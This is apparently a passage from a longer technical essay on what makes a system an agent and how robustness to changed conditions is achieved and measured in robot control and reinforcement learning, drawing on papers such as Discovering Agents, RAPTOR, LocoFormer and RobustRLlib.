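*Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), a summary of work by a team at DeepMind, proposes that an agent is roughly a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock stuck in a pipe may happen to be the best size for reducing the flow of water, but it is not an agent, because it would not be any bigger if the pipe were wider.

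The contrasting example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It goes left or right to look for cheese, but the floor is icy, so it may slip and end up on the wrong side. If the mouse knew the ice had become so slippery that it usually slid the wrong way, it would set off in the opposite direction. An experimenter can test for this by changing the iciness and checking whether the mouse's policy changes. A second experiment cuts the connection between the mouse's position and the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to the iciness, it was responding because of the cheese.

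This definition does not specify when the policy must change. In a comment on the summary, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, who worked on the paper, replied that evolution would have produced a different reflex in a different environment, so the reflex's agency belongs to evolution. Similarly, a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. Everitt suggested the term "proper agents" for systems, such as humans, that can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

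Controller B is like the thermostat. An engineer who knew that the motor ran backwards would have chosen u = +0.5x, so B and its engineer together pass the test, but B alone does not. C is harder to classify. Its commands respond to the drift, but the formula that turns its observations into commands never changes. (A later section considers how far "adaptive" depends on the observer.)

The definition separates agents from other systems, but we can infer little from it about how often either kind succeeds. For example, the rock may block every pipe it is put in, while a mouse may starve because it adapts too slowly.

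### Control through learning

Räz (2016) goes further in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, arguing that an agent must control what it does and can acquire that control only by learning. If designers fix every response in advance, the designers, rather than the agent, control what it does.

Räz illustrates this with the invasion game, in which a simulated learner plays the defender. An attacker moves one step left or right along a line, and the defender blocks it by moving the same way. Before each move, the attacker shows an arrow, but the defender does not know at first what the arrows mean. For each arrow, both moves start with a weight of 1. The defender chooses a move with a probability proportional to its weight, and each successful block adds 1 to that move's weight for the arrow shown. In some versions the defender also forgets, as all the weights drift back towards 1.

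After 250 rounds the arrows reverse their meaning. Räz compares the learner with three defenders that follow rules written by their designers:

| Defender | Before the reversal | Just after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Over 90% | Under 10% | Back to its earlier level |
| Random moves | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hard-wired to follow the arrow | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard-wired to switch after a failure | One possible miss per arrow, then 100% | One miss per arrow | 100% |

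Räz's own example shows that a system can be robust to the reversal without learning in his sense. The learner recovers and the simple hard-wired defender does not, which on its own would suggest that robust success needs learning. But the last defender recovers much faster than the learner, by repeating a move that worked and trying the other one after a failure. Räz accepts that it copes with the reversal but denies that it is an agent, because its designers anticipated what would happen and programmed its response. His argument is therefore about whether the behaviour should be credited to the system or to its designers.

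Learning can even make it harder to recover from a change. Versions that forget more have a lower peak success rate but recover faster. By round 250, a version that forgot nothing would have a weight of about 120 on the right response to each arrow and 1 on the wrong response. Just after the reversal, it would succeed less than 1% of the time, and it would take roughly 1,500 more rounds to get back to 50%.

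Räz also has a practical argument. In a maze of 6 by 9 cells, a version of the learner at first takes several hundred steps to find a goal. With practice it needs about 15, and the shortest possible path is 14. A hard-wired system could not practically store the best path for every possible maze, because each of the 54 cells can be open or blocked, which allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ layouts. However, a short program can avoid this storage by exploring whatever maze it is in, remembering the walls and calculating the shortest path. This program adapts because it uses its recent experience, even though its designers wrote all of it.

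The philosopher Fred Dretske also held that agency requires learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this view with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. For Dretske, eating them is an action only if the bird learned to do it partly because one of its visual states reliably accompanied red pellets. Daniel Dennett objected that evolution or design could have set up the same connection. One reply to Dennett is that thermostats would then count as agents. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying, but grants Dretske the point to discuss another part of the theory. A thermostat keeps a room warm in many kinds of weather whether or not it is an agent, so the reply gives no reason to think that robustness requires learning.

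### Lookup tables

The trouble with storing an answer for every maze can be stated as a theorem. Suppose a policy consists of a finite table of actions for certain cases and a default action for everything else. Let a task be a starting state together with a goal, and let the number of tasks grow without limit. The table covers only finitely many tasks, and on the rest the policy acts exactly like one that always takes the default action. Its expected number of successes can therefore exceed that of the default policy by at most a constant.

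For example, if the table solves 1,000 tasks perfectly and the default action succeeds on 1% of the rest, the policy succeeds on about 11,000 out of a million tasks, or 1.1%. The table's contribution becomes negligible as the number of tasks grows.

A policy whose successes grow faster than those of every constant policy is therefore not a lookup table. If such a policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its history and goal one symbol at a time, it must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. Because its states are finite in number, it must revisit some of them on long inputs, so it must contain a separate loop for each of these actions.

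This lets us infer a little about a policy's structure from its success alone. We can't infer much, because a machine that checks only whether the last symbol is a 0 or a 1 has the required loops, yet it neither learns nor estimates anything. The theorem rules out pure memorisation, but not fixed rules that cover unlimited cases with one formula, as B does.

### Scripts and bodies

Some behaviour succeeds without even a feedback rule. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, moved the joints of simulated robots with simple oscillators. The desired position of each joint follows a wave,

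q(t) = a·sin(θ(t) + φ) + b,

where a is the size of the swing, b is its centre, φ sets its timing relative to the other joints, and θ(t) advances at one speed while the wave is positive and another while it is negative. An optimisation program tunes these numbers in advance, and the joints then follow the waves whatever happens. This makes the oscillators an action script in the form of a rhythm.

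The researchers compared them with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning method that trains a neural network to respond to observations. Both had a million training steps on each task. The table gives average returns.

| Simulated robot | Oscillators | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 1,235 | 4,514 |
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | 2,400 | 10,538 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 1,241 | 4,039 |
| Walker (two legs) | 1,508 | 3,192 |
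| Swimmer | 356 | 240 |

SAC did much better on four of the five tasks, but the ranking reversed on a real four-legged robot with springs in its joints. In simulation, SAC's policy walked at 0.81 metres per second and the oscillators at 0.55. On the real robot, the oscillators reached 0.36 and SAC's policy only 0.04, because it had learned rapid, jerky commands that did not transfer. Raffin and colleagues deliberately trained the policy without randomisation or special rewards, and better training might well have closed the gap.

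Different disturbances harmed the two kinds of controller. When one sensor returned only zeros or got stuck at a large value, SAC's performance fell sharply, while the oscillators, which use no sensor readings, performed as before. But pushes of 5 newtons in random directions, about 50 per episode, made the oscillators perform worse, because they cannot detect that the robot is falling. The robot as a whole still uses feedback, since a simple controller in each joint measures the joint's position and computes the force needed to follow the oscillator's wave.

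Passive walking machines, which are legged frames with no controller, depend even more on the body. They can walk down a gentle slope because gravity replaces the energy lost at each footfall and the swing of the legs corrects small errors. On level ground, gravity no longer replaces that energy, so they stop.

Memorised moves can work perfectly in a deterministic game, where the same action always has the same effect. In Räz's maze, a script of the 14 correct moves reaches the goal every time. Suppose instead that each move has a 10% chance of failing and leaving the player in the same cell. Because the shortest path takes 14 moves, the script now succeeds only if none of them fails, which happens 23% of the time. A fixed rule that gives the best move from each cell would always reach the goal eventually, taking about 15.6 steps on average. It needs no memory, because the best move depends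 only on the current cell.

### Reversing the motor

In the running example, B fails under some changes however long it runs. Suppose someone wires the motor backwards, so that the gain b is −1, and there is no drift. B's command of −0.5x now pushes the position away from zero. The distance grows by half at each step, and after ten steps the position is about 577.

C does worse. Its first command moves the position from 10 to 15 instead of to 5, so C estimates a drift of 10. It then corrects for this nonexistent drift with a motor that runs backwards, and ends at about 1,326. A, the script, ends at 20, the least bad result of the three. C adapts only to drift, and its adaptation makes the result worse when something else has changed.

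No single value of k in the rule u = kx can bring the position to zero for both the normal and the reversed motor. Each step multiplies the position by 1 + k with the normal motor and by 1 − k with the reversed one, so k must be negative for the first and positive for the second.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a similar example in which a little memory is enough. Their system is

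x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), with a = 1.1 or a = −1.1.

Again no rule of the form u = kx stabilises both versions. But the fixed rule u(t) = −0.21·x(t−1), which uses the previous position, stabilises both. Successive positions usually have the same sign when a is 1.1 and usually alternate in sign when a is −1.1, so the previous position indicates which way to push now. Apart from random noise, the position eventually shrinks by about 15% per step in both cases. This rule is on the border between feedback and adaptation, because it uses evidence about a without estimating it.

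The same trick fails on the reversed motor, even with a longer memory. Any rule that adds up past positions with fixed weights gives the same command for both motors if the position has stayed the same for a while. That command pushes the position towards zero with one motor and away from it with the other, so the rule cannot settle the position at zero with both.

A controller that first measures the drift and the motor's gain can bring x to zero and keep it there, for any constant drift and any constant nonzero gain. It plays u = −5 at the first step and u = 0 at the second. Drift alone causes the second movement, and the difference between the two movements gives the gain b. From then on the controller plays u = −(x + d)/b, which brings x to zero at the third step. The experiment uses up one step, and the estimate is wrong if the drift changes between the two measurements.

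A rule without memory can also pass this test if the position always starts at 10 and there is no drift. Suppose the rule commands −5 at positions 10 and 5, +15 at position 15, and 0 at position 0. With the normal motor, the position goes from 10 to 5 to 0. With the reversed motor, it goes from 10 to 15 to 0. The rule needs no memory because the position reaches 15 only if the motor is reversed. This no longer holds if the starting point varies. If the position starts at 15 with a normal motor, the first command sends it to 30.

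The important questions are whether the agent has evidence about its conditions when it chooses an action, and whether its actions depend on that evidence. The evidence may be in the agent's memory or in the world.

### Hidden modes that need different actions

*On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (Galozy, 2026) proves a limit on policies that do not use such evidence. The environment is in one of two hidden modes. At one point the agent receives the same observation in both modes, but the best action differs. The agent may have learned earlier which mode it is in, and Galozy asks how much that changes what it does.

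Let ε be an upper limit on this change. To measure the change, take each action's probability after evidence of one mode and after evidence of the other, and add up the differences. The total is 0 if the agent ignores the evidence and 2 if it always picks different actions. Let Vmax be the best possible return, and suppose that choosing wrongly costs at least Δ. Then

worst-case return ≤ Vmax − (Δ/2)(1 − ε).

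With Vmax = 10, Δ = 8 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 10 − 4 × 0.9 = 6.4. The proof is short enough to follow with these numbers:

1. Call the probability of the right action p₀ in the first mode and p₁ in the second.
2. The policy changes little between modes, so in the second mode it still takes the first mode's best action with a probability of at least p₀ − 0.1.
3. The probabilities of the two actions in the second mode cannot add up to more than 1, so p₀ + p₁ is at most 1.1.
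4. The smaller of p₀ and p₁ is therefore at most 0.55. In that mode the agent is wrong at least 45% of the time, which costs at least 8 × 0.45 = 3.6.

The true limit is slightly lower. If one action loses probability, other actions must gain the same amount, so a total difference of 0.1 allows a single action's probability to change by at most 0.05. Using this in the second step gives 6.2. Under either calculation, a policy that ignores the evidence can guarantee at most 6.

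This is the clearest argument that some robust policies must adapt, and it also shows when adaptation is unnecessary. The lemma requires a conflict in which the right action in one mode is harmful in the other. Drifts between −0.49 and 0.49 produce no such conflict for B, because the same rule succeeds in all of them. A reversed motor produces one, but a wrong first move does little harm when nine steps remain to correct it. If the task lasted only one step, the agent would have to act before it had any evidence of which motor it had, so no policy could do well with both.

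Galozy also tested policies on a small grid where a hidden mode determines which of two goals gives a reward. One policy first makes a detour that reveals the mode. Another skips the detour and always heads for the goal that gives the reward 90% of the time, which earns it a high return. When Galozy reversed the odds, so that this goal gave the reward only 10% of the time, the second policy's return fell sharply, while the first policy's stayed about the same.

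Further training can destroy the ability to adapt. In another experiment, Galozy trained networks with memory on two equally common modes, and they learned to act differently in each. He then continued training with one mode in 98% of episodes. The networks' responses to the two modes became more alike, while their return in the common mode remained stable. Someone monitoring only the average return would not have noticed the loss until the rare mode became common.

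### Training on many simulations

Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training, can produce either a fixed cautious rule or a policy that infers the current settings. Which one it produces depends largely on whether the policy has access to its history.

Suppose the gain in the running example may be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 and there is no drift. The best memoryless rule of the form u = kx is u = −x. At worst it leaves half the distance to zero at each step, undershooting with the weakest motor and overshooting with the strongest. A larger command would overshoot more with the strongest motor, and a smaller one would fall further short with the weakest. A policy with memory can also start with −x, then calculate the gain from how far the position moves and reach zero at the second step. The memoryless rule may still be 2.5 away by then. It is within 0.01 after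 ten steps, so the difference hardly matters if the deadline is generous.

Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, describe the same problem for quadrotors, small aircraft with four propellers. A quadrotor with weak motors may have to abandon a manoeuvre that an agile one could finish. A memoryless policy cannot identify which aircraft it is flying, so training favours the action that saves the weak one.

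A policy with memory can do better than a memoryless one because the simulated conditions usually stay fixed throughout an episode. What the policy learns early in the episode can improve its later actions, and training reinforces responses that use this information. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) reports that policies with memory coped with more variation in training than memoryless ones and transferred better to the real world. Chen and Hu (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved that under mild conditions a policy trained with domain randomization can succeed in the real world without any real training data, and they stress the importance of memory.

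Rapid motor adaptation, another approach from 2021, trains two networks in simulation. The main policy receives a compressed description of the true physical conditions, such as friction and load, and a second network learns to estimate that description from the robot's recent movements. On the real robot, the true conditions are unknown, so the policy uses the second network's estimate instead.

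Fujinami and colleagues note that finding the best policy among all those that use history is generally intractable, even for linear systems. They restrict the search to policies that apply fixed weights to a limited number of past states, and they lengthen the memory gradually during training. They prove that this kind of training finds the best such policy if the simulated systems are fairly similar, so the proof does not cover the large differences for which adaptation is most useful.

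### Robots that infer their conditions

Recent robots adapt to far greater changes than these early systems. Eschmann and colleagues trained 1,000 separate policies, each for a different simulated quadrotor, and then trained one network with memory and only 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. Without retraining, it flew ten real quadrotors that weighed from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. It also flew one with a mixture of two-bladed and three-bladed propellers, although every quadrotor in training had four identical propellers.

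On a fast figure-of-eight course, the general policy's average error on one small quadrotor was 0.19 metres, only slightly worse than the 0.17 metres of a policy trained specially for that aircraft. A simple linear formula applied to the general policy's internal state also predicted the ratio of thrust to weight, accounting for about 95% of the variation between aircraft, although nobody had trained the network to estimate that ratio.

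The network's way of identifying its conditions is also a weakness. Some of the real quadrotors bobbed slowly up and down, and the researchers reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They suspect that the network relies heavily on changes in velocity to estimate what its motors can do. If so, late readings mislead it, much as a weak motor misleads C.

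Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tested adaptation on a four-legged robot that weighs 15.7 kilograms. A network estimates the robot's joint limits and body weight from the last 0.4 seconds of movement and passes the estimates to a walking policy. The robot made ten attempts in each condition:

| Condition | Success with adaptation | Success without |
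|---|---|---|
| Load of 2.5 kg | 70% | 30% |
| Load of 5 kg | 50% | 0% |
| Front right leg limited to 30% of its range | 80% | 20% |
| Front right leg limited to 10% of its range | 30% | 0% |

These differences are large, but the policy without adaptation was at a disadvantage. It was the same walking policy, which had learned to rely on a description of the robot's body. In these tests it received the description of an undamaged, unloaded robot. The experiment shows that correct information helps such a policy. A fixed policy trained to be cautious without any description might have done better than the one in the right-hand column.

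*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did include a cautious policy. In one simulated test, a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kilograms carried a 15-kilogram load. In another, it walked on a slippery floor. The paper compared training on a narrow range of loads and friction, training on a wide range that included both tests, rapid motor adaptation over the same wide range, and retraining for the particular conditions.

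| Method | Success with the load | Success on the slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 3% | 54% |
| Wide range | 0% | 0% |
| Wide range with adaptation | 70% | 95% |
| Retraining | 97% | 99% |

The wide-range policy scored zeros because it learned to walk on its knees. This kept it stable across the whole range, but the researchers wanted the robot to walk upright, so they counted it as failure. If they had measured success as not falling, this cautious policy might have scored well. Adaptation helped a great deal with upright walking, though its success with the load varied widely between three training runs.

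Retraining did best, but it needed about 30 minutes of data from the new conditions, collected with 20 different policies. Dai and colleagues used the data to correct a learned model of the robot, then trained the policy in that model. On the real robot, the original policy failed all five trials with the load and all five on an oily surface. The retrained policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on the oily surface.

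Retraining can also fail if it relies on incorrect estimates of the environment. Another method in the same comparison estimated the load and the friction from the data and retrained the policy in a simulator set to those values. It succeeded 96% of the time with the load but never on the slippery floor, where it had estimated the friction coefficient as 0.89 instead of 0.25.

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) covers the widest range of bodies. It trains a single network on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels, and gives it a memory of up to 18 seconds that can continue after a fall. It then tests the network on simulated versions of ten existing robots that the network had never controlled. On a scale where 1 means reaching a random goal, the network averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Policies trained separately for each robot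 averaged 0.99. A network that knew each robot's body plan but had a much shorter memory averaged 0.78. A different kind of network with memory, trained in the same way, averaged 0.37, so a policy that has a memory does not necessarily learn to use it.

A real robot controlled by the network took two to three seconds to start walking on three legs after the researchers locked one knee. When they removed the lower legs, the robot at first stepped on the spot, then after seven or eight seconds began to move forward with large swings of its thighs. The network's parameters stayed the same throughout. These results show that a robot can respond to a drastic change in its body without further training, but not that a robust policy can do without learning altogether, because the parameters had been trained beforehand.

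Adaptation also takes time, and the robot has to survive while it gathers evidence. When Liu and colleagues ran the network on an unstable two-legged robot without ankle motors, the robot fell on the first attempt. The network kept the memory of the failure, and the robot walked steadily on the third attempt. That is impressive when someone can stand the robot up again, but a cautious rule may be the better choice if the first fall would destroy it.

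## How robustness is tested in control tasks

Experiments can help show whether a cautious rule or an adaptive one works better when the environment changes. Researchers usually train a policy, freeze its parameters, and then change the environment to see whether the policy still produces the same outcome.

### A test from start to finish

For cart-pole, such a test might go as follows:

1. Fix the outcome, such as the pole staying up for 500 steps.
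2. Choose the conditions to vary, such as gravity, pole length and sensor noise, with several sizes of change for each.
3. Train a policy, and decide in advance which version of it to keep, such as the last one.
4. Freeze the policy's parameters. An adaptive policy can still update its memory.
5. Run many episodes under normal conditions, then with one condition changed at a time.
6. Change several conditions together.
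7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with new random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and a different seed produces a policy with different initial weights and different experience.
8. Plot the success rate against the size of each change.

Changing one condition at a time shows which conditions matter, but it can miss failures that occur only when several conditions change together. Controller B, for example, ends at 0.91 in a drift of 0.45 and at 0.56 with a motor at half strength, so it passes both tests. It fails when both changes are made together, ending at 2.26.

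In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 20 learning methods, 14 designed for robustness and six standard ones, on simulated tasks that included walking, reaching, driving and navigating a maze. The tests covered 220 changed conditions. For each method in each condition, five separately trained policies ran 20 episodes each. On three walking robots, they changed gravity, body dimensions and motor strength, one at a time, by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in each direction.

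One of their further experiments shows how much depends on the first step. Two methods trained a robot arm to open a drawer, and both succeeded almost every time in changed conditions. But one kept the strain on the arm's joints within a set limit in 84% of episodes, and the other never did. The methods are equally robust if the outcome is just an open drawer, but they differ greatly if it also includes an undamaged arm.

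### Inside and beyond the training range

A policy may have been trained under some of the test conditions. If training varied gravity by up to 10%, success at a 5% change shows that the policy learned to handle its training conditions, while success at a 30% change shows that it generalised beyond them. Averaging results across both kinds of condition hides this difference.

Chen and colleagues tested domain randomisation, among other methods. For the walking robots, it varied gravity, body dimensions and motor strength by up to 10% during training. The smallest changes in their tests were therefore at the edge of the training range, and the rest were beyond it. For a policy trained only under normal conditions, all of the changes were new.

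They made the boundary explicit for a simulated humanoid:

| Condition | Training range | Test beyond the range |
|---|---|---|
| Contact friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Body mass, relative to normal | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Delay of commands | 20 to 60 ms | 80 ms |

A combination of changes can also be new to an agent that has trained on each change separately. If training varies either mass or friction in each episode but never both, it never includes a heavy robot on a slippery floor.

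In the main comparison, robust and standard methods both scored lower as the changes grew. Robust methods scored higher than standard ones at every size of change, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points for the smallest changes to 5.1 for the largest. On this scale, 0 is usually the score of a random policy and 100 is the score of a strong one.

### Changing conditions during an episode and clearing memory

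A success rate does not show how a policy copes with a change. A tester can investigate this by comparing the effects of changes made before and during an episode, and by clearing the policy's memory partway through the episode.

The table shows the results of these tests on the running example with a drift of 0.8. In the second column, the drift is zero for the first five steps and 0.8 for the last five. In the third, the drift is 0.8 throughout, but the tester clears any stored estimate after five steps. The last row shows a version of C that remeasures the drift after every move. Each entry is the final distance from zero, and a run succeeds if that distance is at most 1.

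| Controller | Drift from the start | Drift from step five | Drift from the start, memory cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.61 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| C, measuring after every move | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

When the change comes before the episode, C does better than B, because only C can cancel a drift this large. When the change comes during the episode, C has already taken its only measurement, so it ends where B does, while the version that keeps measuring recovers.

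Clearing the memory does not affect A or B, which have no memory. C loses the drift estimate it needed to succeed and never replaces it. The version that keeps measuring makes one bad move and then estimates the drift again. In a real test, a brief drop in performance after clearing the memory, followed by recovery, would therefore suggest that the policy continually infers its conditions.

Neither A nor B succeeds in this table, so the table does not distinguish a script from feedback. A tester can tell them apart by comparing their commands, since only B's change with the drift. Success is less reliable evidence of feedback, because a script can also succeed when the body or the environment absorbs the disturbance.

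A walking policy may use its memory to estimate speed or keep track of its stride, so clearing the memory could cause a fall even under normal conditions. The tester should therefore clear it under normal conditions too, and compare the two drops in performance. The tester can also replace the memory with one from an episode under different conditions. If the policy then acts as though those conditions applied, its memory probably contains information about them.

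Chen and colleagues' tests of a one-legged hopping robot included several changes during an episode. In one test the motors had 80% of their normal strength from the start. In another they weakened steadily to 80% over 1,000 steps, and in a third their strength rose and fell between 80% and 120%. A policy that identified the motors' strength only once could cope with the first test but might fail the other two. The researchers also pushed the robot every 250 steps. A push disturbs the robot's state but leaves the physics unchanged, so feedback without memory may be enough to recover from it, as when Xu and Tran tapped their pendulum.

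ATLA-SA, one of the best methods in these tests, trains a policy against a second network that distorts its observations. The policy also has a memory of the last 100 steps so that it can infer a lasting disturbance. The tests never cleared this memory, so they don't show how much of the method's success came from adaptation.

### Scores

The simplest score is the success rate in each condition. Testers often want a single number for a whole curve of success rates, and one option is the area under the curve. Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MSK-Bench*, use this score for a simulated human body with 416 muscles, which has to perform 22 tasks such as standing, running and climbing stairs. They add noise to the commands, add noise to the observations, or change the strength of each muscle at random, and they test five sizes of each disturbance, including zero. The score is

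area = Σ ½(sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)·(δᵢ₊₁ − δᵢ) / δmax,

where sᵢ is the success rate at size δᵢ and δmax is the largest size tested. This is the average height of the curve when straight lines join the points.

One running policy succeeded in 96%, 88%, 2%, 2% and 0% of episodes when muscle strength varied by up to 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The averages of neighbouring points are 92, 45, 2 and 1, and their mean gives an area of 35. A standing policy trained by the same method succeeded in 40%, 32%, 40%, 30% and 30%, for an area of about 34. The areas are almost equal, but the running policy was reliable up to 5% variation and almost always failed at 10% or more, while the standing policy succeeded in 30% to 40% of episodes throughout. The area is the fraction measure from earlier with equal weight on every size of change, so it depends on the test range in the same way. If the tests had stopped at 5%,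 the scores would have been 92 and 36.

The straight lines can also overstate a policy's robustness. Another standing policy always succeeded without sensor noise and always failed at every noise level tested. Its area is still 10, because there is some area under the line from 100% down to 0%.

The worst case is the lowest score across the tested conditions. For muscle strength, it is 0% for the running policy and 30% for the standing one, so the standing policy does better on this measure. The worst case in testing is a weaker result than the guarantees discussed earlier, since an untested condition may be worse. But the lowest of many noisy success rates is also likely to be too low by chance.

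Recovery time is the number of steps between a disturbance and the return of normal performance. An average recovery time can be misleading because it leaves out runs that never recover. Xu and Tran measured a similar quantity, the time a policy takes to swing a pendulum close to upright. Under the strongest noise in one set of simulations, a policy trained without randomisation took 2.42 seconds on average, and one trained with gradually increasing randomisation took 2.58. The first succeeded in 83 of 100 runs and the second in 88, so the second policy's average may be higher only because it includes some difficult runs that the first would have failed.

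A popular robustness score is the share of its normal return that a policy keeps when the environment changes. This score is especially misleading because, like the gap between the best and worst returns, it doesn't measure the level of performance. A policy whose return falls from 1,000 to 900 scores 90%, while one whose return falls from 400 to 396 scores 99%, despite having less than half the first policy's return.

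In an extreme example from tests by Ou and colleagues, the success rate of a walking policy trained with DynSyn-SAC fell from 82% to 48% as command noise increased, which is 59% of its normal rate. The success rate of a policy trained with another method, DepRL, rose from 28% to 44%, which is 157% of its normal rate. Yet the DynSyn-SAC policy succeeded more often at every noise level.

The share also makes no sense for negative returns, which are common when rewards consist of penalties. A fall from −1,000 to −2,000 would count as keeping 200%. Chen and colleagues avoid this by rescaling returns before they compare tasks:

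S = 100·(R − Rmin)/(Rmax − Rmin).

For the hopping robot, Rmin is a random policy's return, about −20, and Rmax is an expert's, about 3,234. A return of 1,607 therefore scores 50.

Choosing a sensible scale for the return does not help if the return does not track success at the task. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) trained simulated robot hands to play the piano and measured their accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of pressed keys that were correct with the share of required keys that were pressed. In one test with four hands, noisy observations left the return almost unchanged while F1 fell from about 0.29 to 0.15. The return may have stayed level because it also rewards fingertips for being near the right keys.

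### Which methods held up

Chen and colleagues tested 16 methods on the hopping robot under different kinds of change. Among methods that learned by interacting with a simulator, domain randomisation did best when the physics changed or commands arrived late. ATLA-SA did best when the experimenters disturbed the observations or commands.

These results do not show that the robust part of each method was responsible for them. The domain-randomised policy used SAC, and methods of that type generally did better on the walking tasks. ATLA-SA had a memory and trained for about 5 million steps, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard method it extends, trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept the longer training because ATLA-SA's developers had used it, but it makes the comparison with PPO less informative.

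It is fairer to compare each robust method with the standard method it builds on than with the average standard method. In the main test, methods that trained in deliberately altered simulators gained 6.6 points over their standard versions, and methods that altered the learning process gained 5.5. The gains were mostly smaller for methods that learned from a fixed set of recorded data. Three of these methods used the data to train a model that generates possible futures. They scored 9.8 points above the average standard method, but most of that lead came from the standard method all three were built on, which they beat by only 2.5 points (uncertainty interval −0.3 to 4.9).

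Even strong methods did poorly when several changes were combined. Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA and the best method that learned from recorded data on the hopping robot, changing friction, mass and motor strength while adding pushes, motor noise and delayed commands. Both methods scored less than half of their normal score, and the combination lowered scores more than any of its parts did alone. A delay of one or two steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) by itself reduced the score by about two thirds.

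The same happened on a task in which a robot arm pushes an object, but there the mass of the arm's links varied from 0.03 to 32 times normal, and the damping in its joints from 0.02 to 1,800 times. Failure over such wide ranges is weak evidence of how the methods would cope with ordinary errors in a simulator.

Ou and colleagues compared four methods on all 22 of their muscle-control tasks. SAC and PPO are standard methods. DepRL explores through coordinated movements that it develops from the body's feedback, and DynSyn-SAC controls related muscles in groups. The table gives average scores out of 100, and the last three columns are areas under the curve.

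| Method | Normal success | Command noise | Sensor noise | Muscle strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynSyn-SAC | 52.0 | 46.7 | 43.4 | 34.8 |
| DepRL | 48.4 | 53.1 | 38.1 | 39.8 |
| SAC | 12.8 | 15.4 | 4.3 | 14.5 |
| PPO | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

DynSyn-SAC succeeded more often in normal conditions, while DepRL did better under two of the three disturbances. But much of this difference comes from which tasks each method could learn. DepRL succeeded at least once on every task, and DynSyn-SAC on 16. A method that never learned to climb stairs scores zero for robustness on that task, even though no disturbance caused the failure.

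A separate comparison shows the same problem. A controller trained to imitate human movements generally did better than DepRL at standing, jumping, walking and running under changes in muscle strength, but it never succeeded on stairs, with or without these changes.

### Whether robustness carries over

Robustness to one kind of disturbance sometimes extends to another. ATLA-SA was trained against distorted observations but also did best under disturbed commands. In the running example, if B's reading is wrong by e, its command is wrong by −0.5e, so a sensing error becomes an action error. A policy that learns to tolerate sensing errors may therefore also learn to tolerate action errors.

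In other cases it does not extend at all. The table gives success rates from Ou and colleagues for three policies as the disturbance increases. After zero, the disturbance sizes are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 for commands and muscle strength, and 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10 for sensor noise.

| Policy | Disturbance | None | 1st size | 2nd size | 3rd size | 4th size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, SAC | Muscle strength | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
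| Standing, SAC | Sensor noise | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Standing, DepRL | Command noise | 94% | 94% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| Standing, DepRL | Muscle strength | 98% | 48% | 28% | 12% | 4% |
| Running, DynSyn-SAC | Sensor noise | 96% | 94% | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Running, DynSyn-SAC | Muscle strength | 96% | 88% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

SAC's standing policy appears perfectly robust in tests that vary only muscle strength, but not at all robust in tests that vary only sensor noise. Sensor noise may disrupt it because its commands change sharply in response to small changes in its readings, but the experiment did not test this. DepRL's standing policy tolerated noisy commands but not altered muscles. These disturbances differ in that noise changes at every step and partly averages out, whereas a weak muscle stays weak for the whole episode.

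Chen and colleagues likewise found that the kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best.

### Comparing different kinds of change

Which change harms performance most depends on how large the tester makes each one. Xu and colleagues used PPO to train two robot hands to play Debussy's *Clair de Lune* under six kinds of disturbance. Disturbances to the hands' commands and starting position reduced performance most, while changes to gravity and to the friction between fingertips and keys generally did less harm.

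The largest constant shift moved the starting position by up to 50 millimetres horizontally. Gravity changed by 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second squared, or about 5% to 15% of its normal value. Larger changes to gravity and smaller ones to the starting position might have reversed the order. Comparing such different conditions requires a common unit, and the difficulty of finding one also affects the distance measure.

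The amount by which a change alters the agent's input can be a poor guide to its effect on performance. Chen and colleagues tested a robot policy built on a large model that takes in camera images and produces movements. At its strongest setting, blurring altered the images by 13% and reduced performance to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered them about seven times as much but had almost no effect on performance. The policy presumably relied on edges and other details that blurring removes and a change in brightness mostly preserves.

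A better solution is to base the size of the disturbances on measurements from where the policy will be used. Hardware logs from the same robot showed a delay of 83 milliseconds and command errors of about 0.02 radians. Chen and colleagues used these values for the second of their four test levels, so readers can see which tests were milder than real conditions and which were harsher.

### Changing the physics during training

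Some tests change the environment during training. In a cart-pole test of this kind, the tester changes gravity and pole mass partway through, keeps training the policy, and records how far the return drops and how many episodes it takes to recover.

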